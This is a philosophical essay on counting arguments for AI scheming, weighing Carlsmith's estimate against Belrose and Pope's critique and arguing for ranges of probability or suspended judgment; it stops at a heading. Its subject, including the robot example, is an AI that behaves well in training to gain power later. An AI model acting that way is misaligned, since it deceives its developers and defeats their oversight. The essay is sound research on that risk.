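# Imprecise Credences and Suspended Judgment as Alternatives to Counting Arguments for AI Scheming

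## Scheming, the counting argument and three ways to express ignorance

An AI schemes if it behaves well in training and tests as a means to gaining power later, for goals its developers did not intend. Good behaviour does not settle whether a model is scheming, because a schemer would also behave well. Some researchers therefore use a counting argument. They argue that far more of the goals training could produce would lead a capable AI to scheme than would not, so scheming deserves a substantial probability even while nobody knows which goals training favours. Some critics reply that such ignorance supports a wide range of probabilities, or no judgment at all, but not a single number derived from counting.

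### Two robots with the same record

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains the fullest statement of the argument. He borrows an illustration from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which developers want a robot to go to location A. They run two training episodes, adjusting the robot after each, and then three deployment episodes without adjusting it.

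Suppose developers want a robot to go to A, and they train it for two episodes before deploying it for three. A robot that wants to be at A goes there every time. Now suppose another robot wants to be at B and understands its situation. If it goes to B during training, the next adjustment will turn it into a robot that goes to A, so it will visit B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can spend all three deployment episodes at B. It therefore goes to A during training, and its training record is identical to the first robot's.

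Carlsmith lists three conditions that a schemer must meet. It must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards (he calls this situational awareness). It must care about something beyond the "episode", his term for the period over which training pushes the model to do well. And it must expect that earning reward now will bring power later, to itself or to other AIs. Many models with unintended goals fail these conditions. For example, a model that cares only about its reward within the episode is not a schemer, though it may well cheat to get that reward.

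### What training selects for

Developers usually train a modern AI with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the AI's numerical weights in many small steps, each making highly rewarded behaviour a little more likely. SGD selects for behaviour, and for goals only to the extent that they affect behaviour.

Suppose a model earns reward by collecting gold coins in a training environment where every round gold object happens to be a coin. A model that wants gold coins and a model that wants round gold objects will score the same. So will a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time and collects coins because it expects good scores to lead to power. The training data cannot distinguish between the three, but a training run produces only one model.

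A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to produce some models over others that fit the data equally well. If researchers knew this bias in enough detail, they would have little use for counting. Carlsmith considers biases towards simplicity and speed. A bias towards simplicity might favour schemers, because so many goals would make a model scheme that some of them are bound to be simple. A bias towards speed would work against schemers, because they must do extra reasoning to work out why good behaviour serves their goals and to look for chances to escape. His best guess is that schemers' disadvantage in speed outweighs their advantage in simplicity, but he thinks both effects could be too small to matter.

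### The counting argument, strict and hazy

The strict form of the argument runs as follows.

1. A model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It must want gold coins, or something that goes very closely with gold coins, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal that reaches beyond the episode: paperclips, staples or happiness, over all time.
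3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Premise 2 depends on a large assumption, which Carlsmith states openly, that scheming is a good strategy for all those goals. If training keeps changing a model's goals however well the model behaves, or if the prospect of power is too remote to be worth the effort, far fewer goals would lead a model to scheme. The word "more" in premise 3 is also loose. The space of goals seems infinite, so strictly the argument needs a way to measure regions of that space rather than count goals.

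The step from 3 to 4 introduces probability. One way to defend it is the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favour one of them. If we know nothing about which individual models SGD is more likely to produce, we treat them all as equally likely, and schemers get most of the probability because there are more of them.

Carlsmith does not accept this step as it stands. Suppose you want to predict where Bob ate, and you do not know whether he likes Mexican, Chinese or Thai food. Put ten Chinese restaurants in his neighbourhood, one Mexican and one Thai. Equal probabilities for restaurants make Chinese food about 83% likely, whereas equal probabilities for cuisines make it 33% likely. If Bob chooses by cuisine, the number of restaurants tells you much less than it seemed to, and SGD might likewise favour schemers or non-schemers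 as a class. (The trouble that this makes for the principle of indifference is an old one in philosophy.)

He also illustrates how quickly selection can overturn a count by supposing that schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. If each training step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps of selection are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run has far more steps. So an enormous majority of schemers among the candidates would not by itself make a schemer the likely result.

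What Carlsmith does endorse is weaker, and he calls it the hazy counting argument:

1. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, assuming again that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So, unless someone has a strong further account of why training will not select a schemer, the possibility should get substantial weight.

The number of goals that could lead to a behaviour still matters here. A model could in principle seek high reward because it wants the staff who built it to get a raise. Carlsmith would not give that possibility significant weight by default, since it depends on one peculiar goal, while a great many goals could lead to scheming. But he has no rule for turning the variety of goals into a probability. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", says that it still influences him, and describes it as mainly a move towards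 agnosticism about what SGD prefers.

He also estimates a probability of about 25% that a particular kind of model would scheme, meaning that it would perform well in substantial part as a strategy for getting power later, for itself or for other AIs. The estimate assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than human level, and that developers made it by methods that were ordinary in 2023: pre-training on large amounts of data, then reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the outputs that people rate highly), on varied real-world tasks with long horizons. He did not derive the figure from a quantitative model, and says that he is "just pulling a number from my gut". He thinks that shorter tasks, or adversarial training before the model understands its situation, might lower the risk, and that greater capability would raise it.

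He describes his main argument as a move towards agnosticism, but ends up with a single probability. Many philosophers see no contradiction in this, because they think an agnostic should have a single probability too. Others disagree, and understanding their view requires a few technical concepts.

### Credences and sets of credences

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.25 that a model schemes must, to be coherent, have a credence of 0.75 that it does not.

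Credences guide choices through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a ticket costs 20 and pays 100 if the model schemes. The buyer gains 80 if the model schemes and loses 20 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.25 in scheming, the ticket's expected value is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = 5, so it is worth buying.

An imprecise credence replaces the single number with several. Formally, the believer has a credal set, which is a set of probability functions that each assign a probability to every claim under consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens it to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. If three members assign scheming probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the ticket has expected values of −10, 20 and 70, and the members disagree about whether to buy it.

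The lower probability of a claim is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Here they are 0.1 and 0.9. The upper probability of scheming is always 1 minus the lower probability of not scheming. When new evidence arrives, we update each function by conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for exact credences. The new credence in a claim is the old credence that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the old credence in the evidence.

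A range from 0.1 to 0.9 need not mean that the believer has failed to find a correct probability within it. Nor does it mean that every value is equally likely to be correct. Someone who thought the values were equally likely could average them and would be back at 0.5.

The usual example used to motivate imprecise credences has two coins. You know that one is fair, and you have seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. You know nothing about the other. If you have exact credences and follow the principle of indifference, your credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins, even though your evidence about them is very different. Defenders of imprecise credences give heads exactly 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin. That range is called a vacuous credence because it rules nothing out. Defenders of exact credences reply that they can mark the difference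 too, because a few tosses will shift their credence about the unknown coin a good deal and their credence about the fair coin hardly at all.

### "Will this model scheme?"

Suppose that three people who know little about how training shapes goals hear this question. One answers with a credence of 0.5. Another gives a range from 0.1 to 0.9. That range is already a substantive opinion, since it excludes a 1% chance of scheming. The third suspends judgment.

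Suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but it would be odd to call them agnostic about it. Friedman (2013), in *Suspended Judgment*, argues from cases like this that suspension is an attitude, a settled indecision about whether something is true. Having thought about the question is not enough either. In one of her examples, a man begins to wonder about something, the plumber calls, and he forgets the question. He has not suspended judgment, even though he still has no belief. By the same standard, a developer who never asked whether its model schemes cannot claim to be suspending judgment about it.

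The three answers differ in what they imply about further claims. Suppose there are ten models, and whether one schemes has no bearing on whether another does. (This is artificial, since real models that share training methods would probably not be independent.) A person who expresses ignorance about each model with a credence of 0.5 must then be nearly certain about the group, with a credence of about 0.999 that at least one of the ten schemes and about 0.001 that all of them do. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for each model, the probability that at least one schemes runs from about 0.65 to almost 1, and the probability that all do runs from almost 0 to about 0.35. These commitments are much weaker, but they grow with the number of models. For fifty models, the lower probability that at least one schemes is above 0.99.

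A person who suspends judgment seems free to resist all this. If you have no evidence about any of the models, you may have none about whether at least one of them schemes, and it seems reasonable to suspend judgment on that too. In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, Del Rio (2022) uses an argument of this kind, taken from another paper by Friedman, to show that suspension cannot be a credence of 0.5 or any narrow band around it. Given enough independent claims, the credence that at least one is true will move outside any band that stops short of 0 and 1. A vacuous credence avoids this problem, because a range from 0 to 1 for each model allows the same range for the claim that at least one schemes. Del Rio nonetheless denies that suspension is a vacuous credence, because he argues that this would rule out comparisons of confidence that people can plainly make.

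The answers also respond differently to slight evidence. Suppose a clue found in 55% of schemers and 50% of other models turns up in this one. Conditionalisation moves a credence of 0.5 to about 0.52. That is enough to change behaviour, because the expected value of a bet on scheming that costs 50 and pays 100 rises from zero to about 2.4. The range moves too, from 0.1–0.9 to roughly 0.11–0.91, but the expected value of the same bet still runs from about −39 to about 41, so the believer remains undecided. This is a general difference between indecision and indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either one if it is slightly improved, while someone who is undecided may still have no preference.

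It can also be reasonable to keep suspending judgment after a clue of this size. Del Rio imagines a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing ones. If 500,001 of 1,000,001 tickets win, your credence that yours is a winner should be slightly above 0.5, but it would be strange to conclude that you have won, and suspending judgment seems sensible. Friedman likewise allows that a person who suspends judgment may lean towards one side without having decided that it is true. Suspended judgment includes no rule for how much evidence should end it, whereas conditionalisation fixes the next credence, or range of credences, exactly.

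## The dispute between Carlsmith and his critics, and what the critics offer instead

The year after Carlsmith's report appeared, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked both forms of the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If they are right, most of the other reasons for expecting schemers may be weaker too. Carlsmith thinks these reasons rely on some version of the argument, because a wide variety of goals that lead to scheming also makes it easier for training to land near one of them or to find a simple one.

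### The same argument about overfitting

A neural network overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope build an argument about overfitting with the same steps as Carlsmith's strict argument. A network that generalises must implement a fairly specific function, while a network that overfits can do almost anything on examples it has not seen. So more networks overfit than generalise, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits. According to their essay, many researchers did expect this before the rise of deep learning, assuming that a model with more adjustable numbers than data points was bound to overfit.

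Their worked example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trains on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a given new problem right, and about a 1 in 8 trillion chance of getting three new problems right. Yet real networks trained on these problems learn to add numbers they have not seen.

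Belrose and Pope reject the explanation that the count should have left out the bad functions because networks cannot represent them. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent these functions but SGD avoids them. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples, and obtained networks with nearly perfect training scores that did no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, although there were bad solutions close by with accuracy below 53%.

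Some readers objected in the comments that the parallel counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's weights, and many more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a count of settings could have predicted that networks generalise. Another reader asked what counting adds if we first have to weigh the candidates by simplicity. I think this is the right question, but it challenges a bare count of goals as much as it challenges the parallel.

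A more serious difference between the two cases is that testing a network on new examples can reveal overfitting, but a capable schemer would pass the same test. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of getting the coin, and putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to fix this. But a schemer that wanted paperclips would fetch the coin wherever the developers put it. The success of deep learning shows that you can't infer that training will probably produce a property just because most candidates have it, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers.

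### Indifference, dice and goals

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for both arguments. They say it works for coins and dice because people make them so that each side comes up about equally often. Even there it fails if you apply it to the wrong quantity, such as a die's orientation in space. If all orientations were equally likely when a die came to rest, dice would often end up balanced on a corner.

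Some philosophers keep a restricted version of the principle of indifference. Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope discuss, would apply it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If an AI's goal explains its behaviour, this version lets us spread our credence evenly over goals but not over behaviours. It might therefore justify counting goals without justifying counting functions.

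Belrose and Pope do not accept Huemer's view, but they also argue against applying it here. They think that talk of an AI's goals describes patterns in its behaviour, and that a network is unlikely to contain a separate "slot" into which training could put any goal. Carlsmith is not persuaded that goals explain so little. He gives the example of a person who buys a flight to New York because she wants to be there, and whose idea of that goal helps cause the purchase. He agrees that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if models have goals only in a thin sense, but he worries about models that plan as explicitly as strategic people do.

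### From "no evidence" to 0.1%

Belrose and Pope reject indifference but do not suspend judgment. They conclude that we should assign a very low credence, "perhaps 0.1% or less", to scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems.

Rejecting indifference does not by itself justify a near-zero probability of scheming. If the counting argument was your only reason for assigning a high probability, losing it does not give you a reason to assign a low one. Belrose and Pope write as though the probability should fall to nearly zero once the arguments for worrying are gone. That makes sense when we already know that such hypotheses are rarely true. If the only evidence that your neighbour is a spy turns out to be worthless, you should go back to thinking that he almost certainly isn't, because very few people are spies. We have no comparable record of how often training turns highly capable,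 goal-directed models into schemers.

Scheming is a specific and elaborate story, and perhaps it deserves a low starting probability for that reason. But it is hard to defend this reasoning without appealing to the many other ways things could have gone, which is something like counting.

So the 0.1% has to come from evidence about inductive biases, and Belrose and Pope claim to have some. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty implementing the chains of reasoning that scheming needs. They also say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape. And they see no plausible account of inductive biases that would favour schemers. They make these points only briefly and promise a fuller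 treatment later.

I doubt that these biases are strong enough. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can chain many steps together, even if each pass through the network is shallow. Useful models also already change their behavior abruptly. For example, a good assistant does something quite different when the word "not" is added to an instruction. The biases may still exist, but they would have to be very strong to bring Carlsmith's 25% down to 0.1%. That takes evidence about 333 times as likely if the model is not a schemer as if it is. The same evidence would turn a range of 10% to 90% into one of about 0.03% to 2.6%.

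The two figures are also probabilities of different things. Carlsmith's 25% assumes a model that is coherently goal-directed and understands its situation, while Belrose and Pope's figure covers future AI systems in general, and they doubt that training will produce the kind of goals he has in mind. For the two figures to agree, about 0.4% of future systems would have to meet Carlsmith's conditions, assuming no other systems could scheme. Some of the apparent disagreement about scheming may therefore be a disagreement about what sort of models developers will build.

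### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith welcomed the essay but said it gave him little reason to worry less. He applies the hazy argument to a newly trained superintelligent model that understands its training and earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. He thinks we should be "pretty worried" if we have no strong reason to think that SGD favours the goals of non-schemers. The argument is for people who are agnostic about SGD, and it applies only until they have a better basis for judgment.

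To defend this, he brings back Bob, whose dinner we were trying to predict. This time Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing about Bob's tastes, Carlsmith would put a "hefty" probability on Chinese food. If we then learned that Bob went out last week in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf, we would have guessed wrong by counting venues. Carlsmith doesn't think this should change our view of Bob's dinner very much.

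The golf example stands for overfitting. Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would once have given a substantial probability to SGD's overfitting, and he doesn't see this as a problem. An agnostic will often give substantial probability to things that turn out false, and someone who knew the paradoxes of indifference but nothing about machine learning should not have been very surprised if networks had overfit.

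This is a fair answer if Bob has chosen golf only once, but the record on overfitting is much longer. Researchers have trained enormous numbers of networks on many kinds of tasks, and they would have been wrong again and again if they had predicted the results by counting functions. If Bob had passed over the most common kind of venue hundreds of times, we should stop using the number of venues to predict what he does. We still wouldn't conclude that he avoids Chinese food. We wouldn't know what he likes, which is a reason to adopt a wide range of probabilities or suspend judgment, but not to settle on 0.1%.

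Carlsmith also considers whether the record on overfitting is evidence against schemers specifically. It would be if we could identify something SGD prefers that non-schemers have and schemers lack. If SGD prefers models that behave the same way in training and on new data, a schemer in one sense qualifies, since it pursues the same goal in both. If SGD prefers simplicity, we need to know whether schemers are simpler, and some of the arguments for scheming rely on the claim that they are. Carlsmith says that if critics have real evidence that SGD's inductive biases disfavour schemers, they should argue for that directly, since such evidence could overcome any worry the counting argument created.

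He also objects that the essay leaves out two arguments that depend on the path training takes. In the first, a model acquires an ambitious goal by accident, later comes to understand its training, and begins to play along. In the second, training pushes a model towards whichever goal earns full reward with the least change to the model, and that goal is a schemer's. The number of goals that lead to scheming matters to both arguments, but he does not think either merely restates the counting argument.

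Carlsmith's last challenge is the hardest for anyone who wants to do without the principle of indifference. Suppose one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer. How likely is it to be Mortimer P. Snodgrass? Or suppose you wake up in one of 1,000 white rooms. How likely is it to be number 734? Nobody designed the town or the rooms to give fair odds, as people design dice, but it is very tempting to spread your credence over all the candidates, if not perfectly evenly. Carlsmith wants critics to explain why this is reasonable, and why the same reasoning doesn't give schemers a substantial probability.

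### Who actually proposes a range?

Very few people do, and those who come closest are mostly talking about something other than scheming.

The philosopher and researcher Jesse Clifton discussed the counting argument in a 2025 essay on how reasons should guide beliefs and choices. He finds the argument reasonable on its face, but says he has little idea how to put any particular indifference prior over the goals that training might produce ("over what specific space, for starters?"), or how to adjust one given how language models have behaved so far. A prior is a probability assigned before seeing the evidence. Deferring to others does not help him much either. Some very able people think AI is likely to kill everyone, others who seem at least as careful think it less likely, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, give it about a 1% chance on average. If pressed for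 a number, he might say "maybe 10-90%".

That range is for AI doom and can't be applied to scheming, because AI might cause a catastrophe without scheming, and a schemer might fail to cause one. Clifton puts little trust in the range himself. He says it would be more honest to point at the heap of considerations and shrug, which is closer to suspending judgment. The range also leaves out the superforecasters' 1%, so choosing it already required some of the weighing that he says he does not know how to do.

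In May 2026 a post on the online forum LessWrong compared counting arguments with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, 1/2 if a point is chosen at random along a radius and the chord is drawn through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is chosen at random from the whole disc. The post concludes that "random" means nothing, for chords or for goals, until we know how the sampling works.

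One reader replied that goals friendly to humans will take up a tiny part of the space of possible goals on almost any reasonable way of measuring it. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that most possible genomes for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it no legs, yet evolution still produced legs fairly easily.

The reader also asked whether the author was recommending a probability of one half or an uncertainty without numbers. The author answered that "maybe" it was Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which is uncertainty to which we cannot attach probabilities. The author added that the point might only be that ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior and updates it, can make people overconfident. When the reader asked about a bet, the author described being unwilling to bet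 at odds near even and more willing as the odds moved further away, which is roughly how someone with a range of probabilities would bet. But the author had not given the idea much thought and was not sure of endorsing it. The author also allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny.

The fullest defence of a range is in *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, another forum essay about doom. People may start with very different views about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but they will reach nearly the same number once they have measurements of its orbit. AI is different, according to the essay, because the rival views differ about how the whole process works and all of them fit what has happened so far. Suppose one view makes doom 80% likely, another makes it 5% likely, and both predict the record to date equally well. The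 usual rule for updating then leaves the odds between the two views unchanged. The evidence narrows the probability to a range, not a single number, a situation econometricians call partial identification.

New evidence may not bring the two sides closer together, even when it is relevant. Suppose a new model finds many previously unknown security flaws in software. One side raises its estimate because it takes this as a sign that capabilities are growing faster than control, while the other lowers its estimate because it expects the scare to prompt regulation.

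A reader objected that an ideal reasoner could surely settle the matter using the huge amount of relevant evidence about algorithms, economics and politics. I think the objection has some force. The essay assumes that the rival views fit everything we know equally well, and it would have to show this for actual views, one piece of evidence at a time. But this assumption is more plausible for scheming than for doom in general, as the example of the two robots with identical training records shows.

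Others arrive at a range, or something like agnosticism, in a different way. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared superhuman AI with various precedents and analogies. The prior for such AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts may be only guesses and that policymakers should not rely on them. Neither work gives a probability for scheming.

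Critics can reject counting arguments without becoming agnostics. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares arguments for inevitable doom with the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random, and the ones we use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Developers likewise start from human data and existing models. Gyges concludes that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but that the size of the space of minds does not make one inevitable. This is a claim about the structure of training, and someone who accepts it doesn't need a wide range of credences to express ignorance.

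A critic might replace Carlsmith's 25% with a range from 10% to 90%, but hardly anyone has developed a defence of that range as a view about scheming. The critic has to rely on the general case for imprecise credences, and so has to deal with Mr Snodgrass.

### Townspeople and goals

Can you say that Snodgrass is very unlikely to be the murderer and still refuse to say how likely a model is to scheme?

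Defenders of imprecise credences can't conclude that Snodgrass is probably innocent just because we have no reason to single him out. We have no reason to favour heads on the unknown coin either, and they still give heads a vacuous credence. If they treated Snodgrass the same way, they would have no view about whether he is probably innocent, which is absurd.

The philosopher Seamus Bradley says we might want rational credences not to depend on irrelevant differences in how a situation is presented. Swapping two names on the town register looks like an irrelevant difference, so Snodgrass and his neighbour should get the same credence. But that credence doesn't have to be 1 in 1,000, because giving everybody a range from 0 to 1 also passes the test.

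Knowing how the name came up narrows the range. If I pick a name from the register at random, the chance that I have picked the murderer is exactly 1 in 1,000, whoever the murderer is. Every probability function in your credal set will assign that probability, because it follows from how I picked. Carlsmith's question about Snodgrass supports a range nearly as narrow, since we know a fair amount about murder and none of it suggests that being called Snodgrass is a clue. Age and sex might change the probability a little, but a defender of ranges can accept a narrow range around 1 in 1,000 without accepting a general principle of indifference.

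The counting argument is about a whole class of goals, and the number of goals in a class is not enough to establish how probable the class is. Suppose one of a town's 1,000 residents has committed a murder. 600 residents have surnames in the first half of the alphabet, and 600 residents are women. It is reasonable to be about 60% confident that the murderer's surname is in the first half of the alphabet, but not that the murderer is a woman, since most murderers are men. The share of residents in a group is a good guide to the probability that the murderer belongs to it only if membership in the group is unrelated to committing murder.

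Whether a goal is a schemer's is more like a person's sex than their surname, in that it could plausibly affect selection. Carlsmith's points about speed and simplicity are reasons to think that SGD favors either schemers or non-schemers, though we don't know which or by how much.

We may have no reason to think that training favours a schemer that wants paperclips over a schemer that wants staples, so those two can have equal credences. This symmetry helps us divide the total credence in schemers among their possible goals, but not decide how large that total should be. Suppose there were 1,000 possible goals for schemers and 10 for non-schemers. Equal credences for all of them would make a schemer about 99% likely. But we could treat all schemers' goals alike, and all non-schemers' goals alike, and still give schemers only 10% in total. Each schemer's goal would then have 0.01%, and each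 non-schemer's goal 9%. The strict counting argument needs a symmetry between schemers' goals and non-schemers' goals, such as wanting paperclips for all time and wanting gold coins now, and nobody has defended one.

The town also has a register of its residents, and everyone agrees what counts as one person, but it is unclear how to count goals. For example, wanting paperclips on Earth and wanting paperclips anywhere could be one goal or two.

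A defender of ranges can therefore answer Carlsmith's challenge, at least for the strict argument. The hazy argument is harder to dismiss, because "hefty" is not very precise. Counting cuisines instead of restaurants cuts Bob's chance of eating Chinese food from about 91% to 33%, but both are hefty. Carlsmith could likewise drop the exact number and say that any sensible range for scheming should stay well above zero. A critic who disagrees needs a way of dividing up the possibilities that makes scheming improbable, and a reason to take that division seriously.

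## One set of goals counted four ways: how a range of probabilities arises

To give every possibility an equal probability, you first need a list of possibilities, and the same facts usually allow several lists. Bertrand's paradox, about the chords of a circle, is the best-known example, and Belrose and Pope used paradoxes of this kind to argue against counting goals. A puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen has easier arithmetic.

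### Cubes, wine and water

A factory makes cubes with sides of any length up to 2 metres, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have a side of 1 metre or less?

If you give equal weight to equal ranges of side length, the answer is 1/2. But the area of each face can be anything up to 4 square metres, and a cube has a side of 1 metre or less exactly when each face has an area of 1 square metre or less. Equal weights over area therefore make the answer 1/4. Equal weights over volume, which can be anything up to 8 cubic metres, make it 1/8.

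More generally, if you spread your credence evenly over the kth power of the side, the answer is 1/2<sup>k</sup>, which is about 0.001 for the tenth power and about 0.93 for the tenth root. Hardly anyone would choose to measure cubes this way, but the rule of equal weights doesn't forbid it.

Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, distinguishes two kinds of symmetry in the puzzle. The cubes with a side of 1 metre or less are the same cubes as those with a face of 1 square metre or less, so we have a positive reason to give both descriptions the same credence. He calls this an explicit invariance. We assume that short sides are as likely as long ones only by default, because we have no reason to think otherwise. No single probability function can satisfy the explicit invariance and the defaults for both length and area.

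One popular response is to use the description we started with. If someone tells you about a factory that makes cubes of random side length, you spread your credence evenly over length and derive your other credences from that. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, finds it implausible that one description should be privileged in this way, and he discusses a case where the descriptions are too alike for either to be. A glass contains wine and water, and you know only that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2. You can turn either description into the other by swapping the words "wine" and "water", but equal weights over the first ratio give a probability of 1/3 that there is no more water than wine, while equal weights over the second give 2/3.

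We can treat the two ratios alike by making the probability density at each ratio proportional to 1 divided by that ratio. The answer is then 1/2 whichever ratio we use. But this gives up the idea we began with, that equal stretches of a ratio should get equal weights. Norton also argues that even simple problems can have several competing symmetries, each of which constrains the probabilities differently.

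At the factory, you could find the right answer by learning how the machine works. If a worker spins a dial to set the side length, the answer is 1/2. If the machine pours out a random volume of plastic and shapes it into a cube, the answer is 1/8. For AI goals, the corresponding mechanism is the inductive bias of SGD, and nobody knows enough about it to choose between the counts.

### Four counts of the same goals

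Suppose that the 1,000 possible goals for schemers and 10 for non-schemers from the earlier example would all earn a model high reward in training. Here are four ways to spread credence over this same set of goals, either evenly or by a simple rule.

First, you could treat "schemer" and "not a schemer" as the two possibilities and give each 0.5.

You could also divide the models by why they do well in training. Carlsmith distinguishes four classes: models that want what the training rewards, models that want something else that correlates with it, models that want the reward itself, and schemers. If each class is equally probable, schemers get a probability of 0.25.

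Counting all 1,010 goals separately gives schemers about 0.99, as before.

The last method favours simple goals. We write each goal in some fixed code of zeros and ones, and halve its weight for every extra digit (or bit). Suppose each scheming goal takes 20 bits, because it has to reach beyond the episode, and each of the others takes 10. A scheming goal then has a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup>, and any other goal has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, which is 1,024 times as much. The thousand scheming goals together weigh slightly less than one of the others, and the probability of a schemer is about 0.09.

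| What gets the weight | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Two classes, equally | 0.50 |
| Four classes, equally | 0.25 |
| 1,010 goals, equally | 0.99 |
| 1,010 goals, halved for each bit of description | 0.09 |

Someone who wants an exact credence has to choose one of these numbers or combine them. A defender of imprecise credences can keep all four probability functions in the credal set. The lower probability of scheming is then 0.09 and the upper probability is 0.99. (Many defenders would also include every mixture of the four, which fills in the values between but leaves the endpoints where they are.)

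The same set gives a much narrower range to more specific claims. Suppose each method gives every scheming goal the same probability. The probability that the model is a schemer that wants paperclips is then 0.0005 on the first count, 0.00025 on the second, about 0.001 on the third and about 0.0001 on the fourth. So you can be confident that the model isn't scheming for paperclips while having almost no view on whether it is scheming at all. A defender of ranges would like to treat Mr Snodgrass the same way.

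### Balance, weight and neutrality

Why keep all four, when it would be simpler to pick the most sensible one?

The main argument is that a credence should reflect how much evidence you have as well as which way it points. The philosopher James Joyce calls the amount of evidence its weight and the direction its balance. The idea of weight goes back to Keynes, who noted that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but gives us "a more substantial basis" for our conclusion either way. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book did much to establish the theory of imprecise probabilities, held that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. In the invented case, we have a list of goals but no evidence about how training chooses among them. As with the unknown coin, a credence of 0.5 would not reflect this lack of evidence.

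Joyce also objects to how much an exact credence commits you to. His example uses a coin of unknown bias, but training runs work equally well. Suppose that a training method produces schemers in some fixed share of runs, and you spread your credence evenly over all the possible shares. In 100 independent runs, every number of schemers from 0 to 100 is then equally likely. The probability of fewer than 17 schemers is therefore 17/101, very slightly higher than the 1/6 probability of rolling a one with a fair die, so you should prefer a bet on fewer than 17 schemers to a bet on the die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin can have grounds for such a fine preference. You could avoid this preference by spreading your credence unevenly, but any exact credence will commit you to something just as specific.

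A wide range of probabilities for scheming can result from having very little evidence or from having a lot of evidence that conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one who tells you that a coin favours heads and one who tells you that it favours tails. You have more evidence than you had before they spoke, but you may still need a wide range. Research on SGD could have the same effect if some of it favoured schemers and some of it didn't.

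Norton argues that ordinary probabilities can't express neutrality, because they don't distinguish a claim that the evidence leaves open from one that it counts against. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, gives two examples about Shakespeare. If you have no idea how long *The Tempest* is, and 20,000 lengths seem equally plausible, you have to give each length, including exactly 16,633 words, a probability of 1 in 20,000. The claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of *Forbidden Planet*, a film from 1956, also has a tiny probability. But you would be astonished to learn that he wrote the screenplay, whereas you would have no reason to be astonished if the play turned out to be 16,633 words long.

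Norton concludes that no probability can represent complete ignorance. Suppose you have no idea whether a model is scheming for paperclips, and no idea whether it is scheming for staples. You may well have no idea whether it is scheming for one or the other. In Norton's state of ignorance, all three claims have the same status, and so do their negations. Probabilities can't follow this pattern, because if two incompatible claims each have a probability of 0.3, the claim that one of them is true has a probability of 0.6.

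Benétreau-Dupin shows that credal sets can do most of what Norton asks. If the set contains every probability function, each of these claims gets the range from 0 to 1. But Norton has expressed scepticism about using imprecise probabilities for this purpose, which makes it awkward for defenders of ranges to rely on him. The four counts also don't express his kind of ignorance, because they give paperclips a low and narrow range. His argument supports the vacuous credence much better than the range from 0.09 to 0.99.

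### Why 0.09 and not 0.08?

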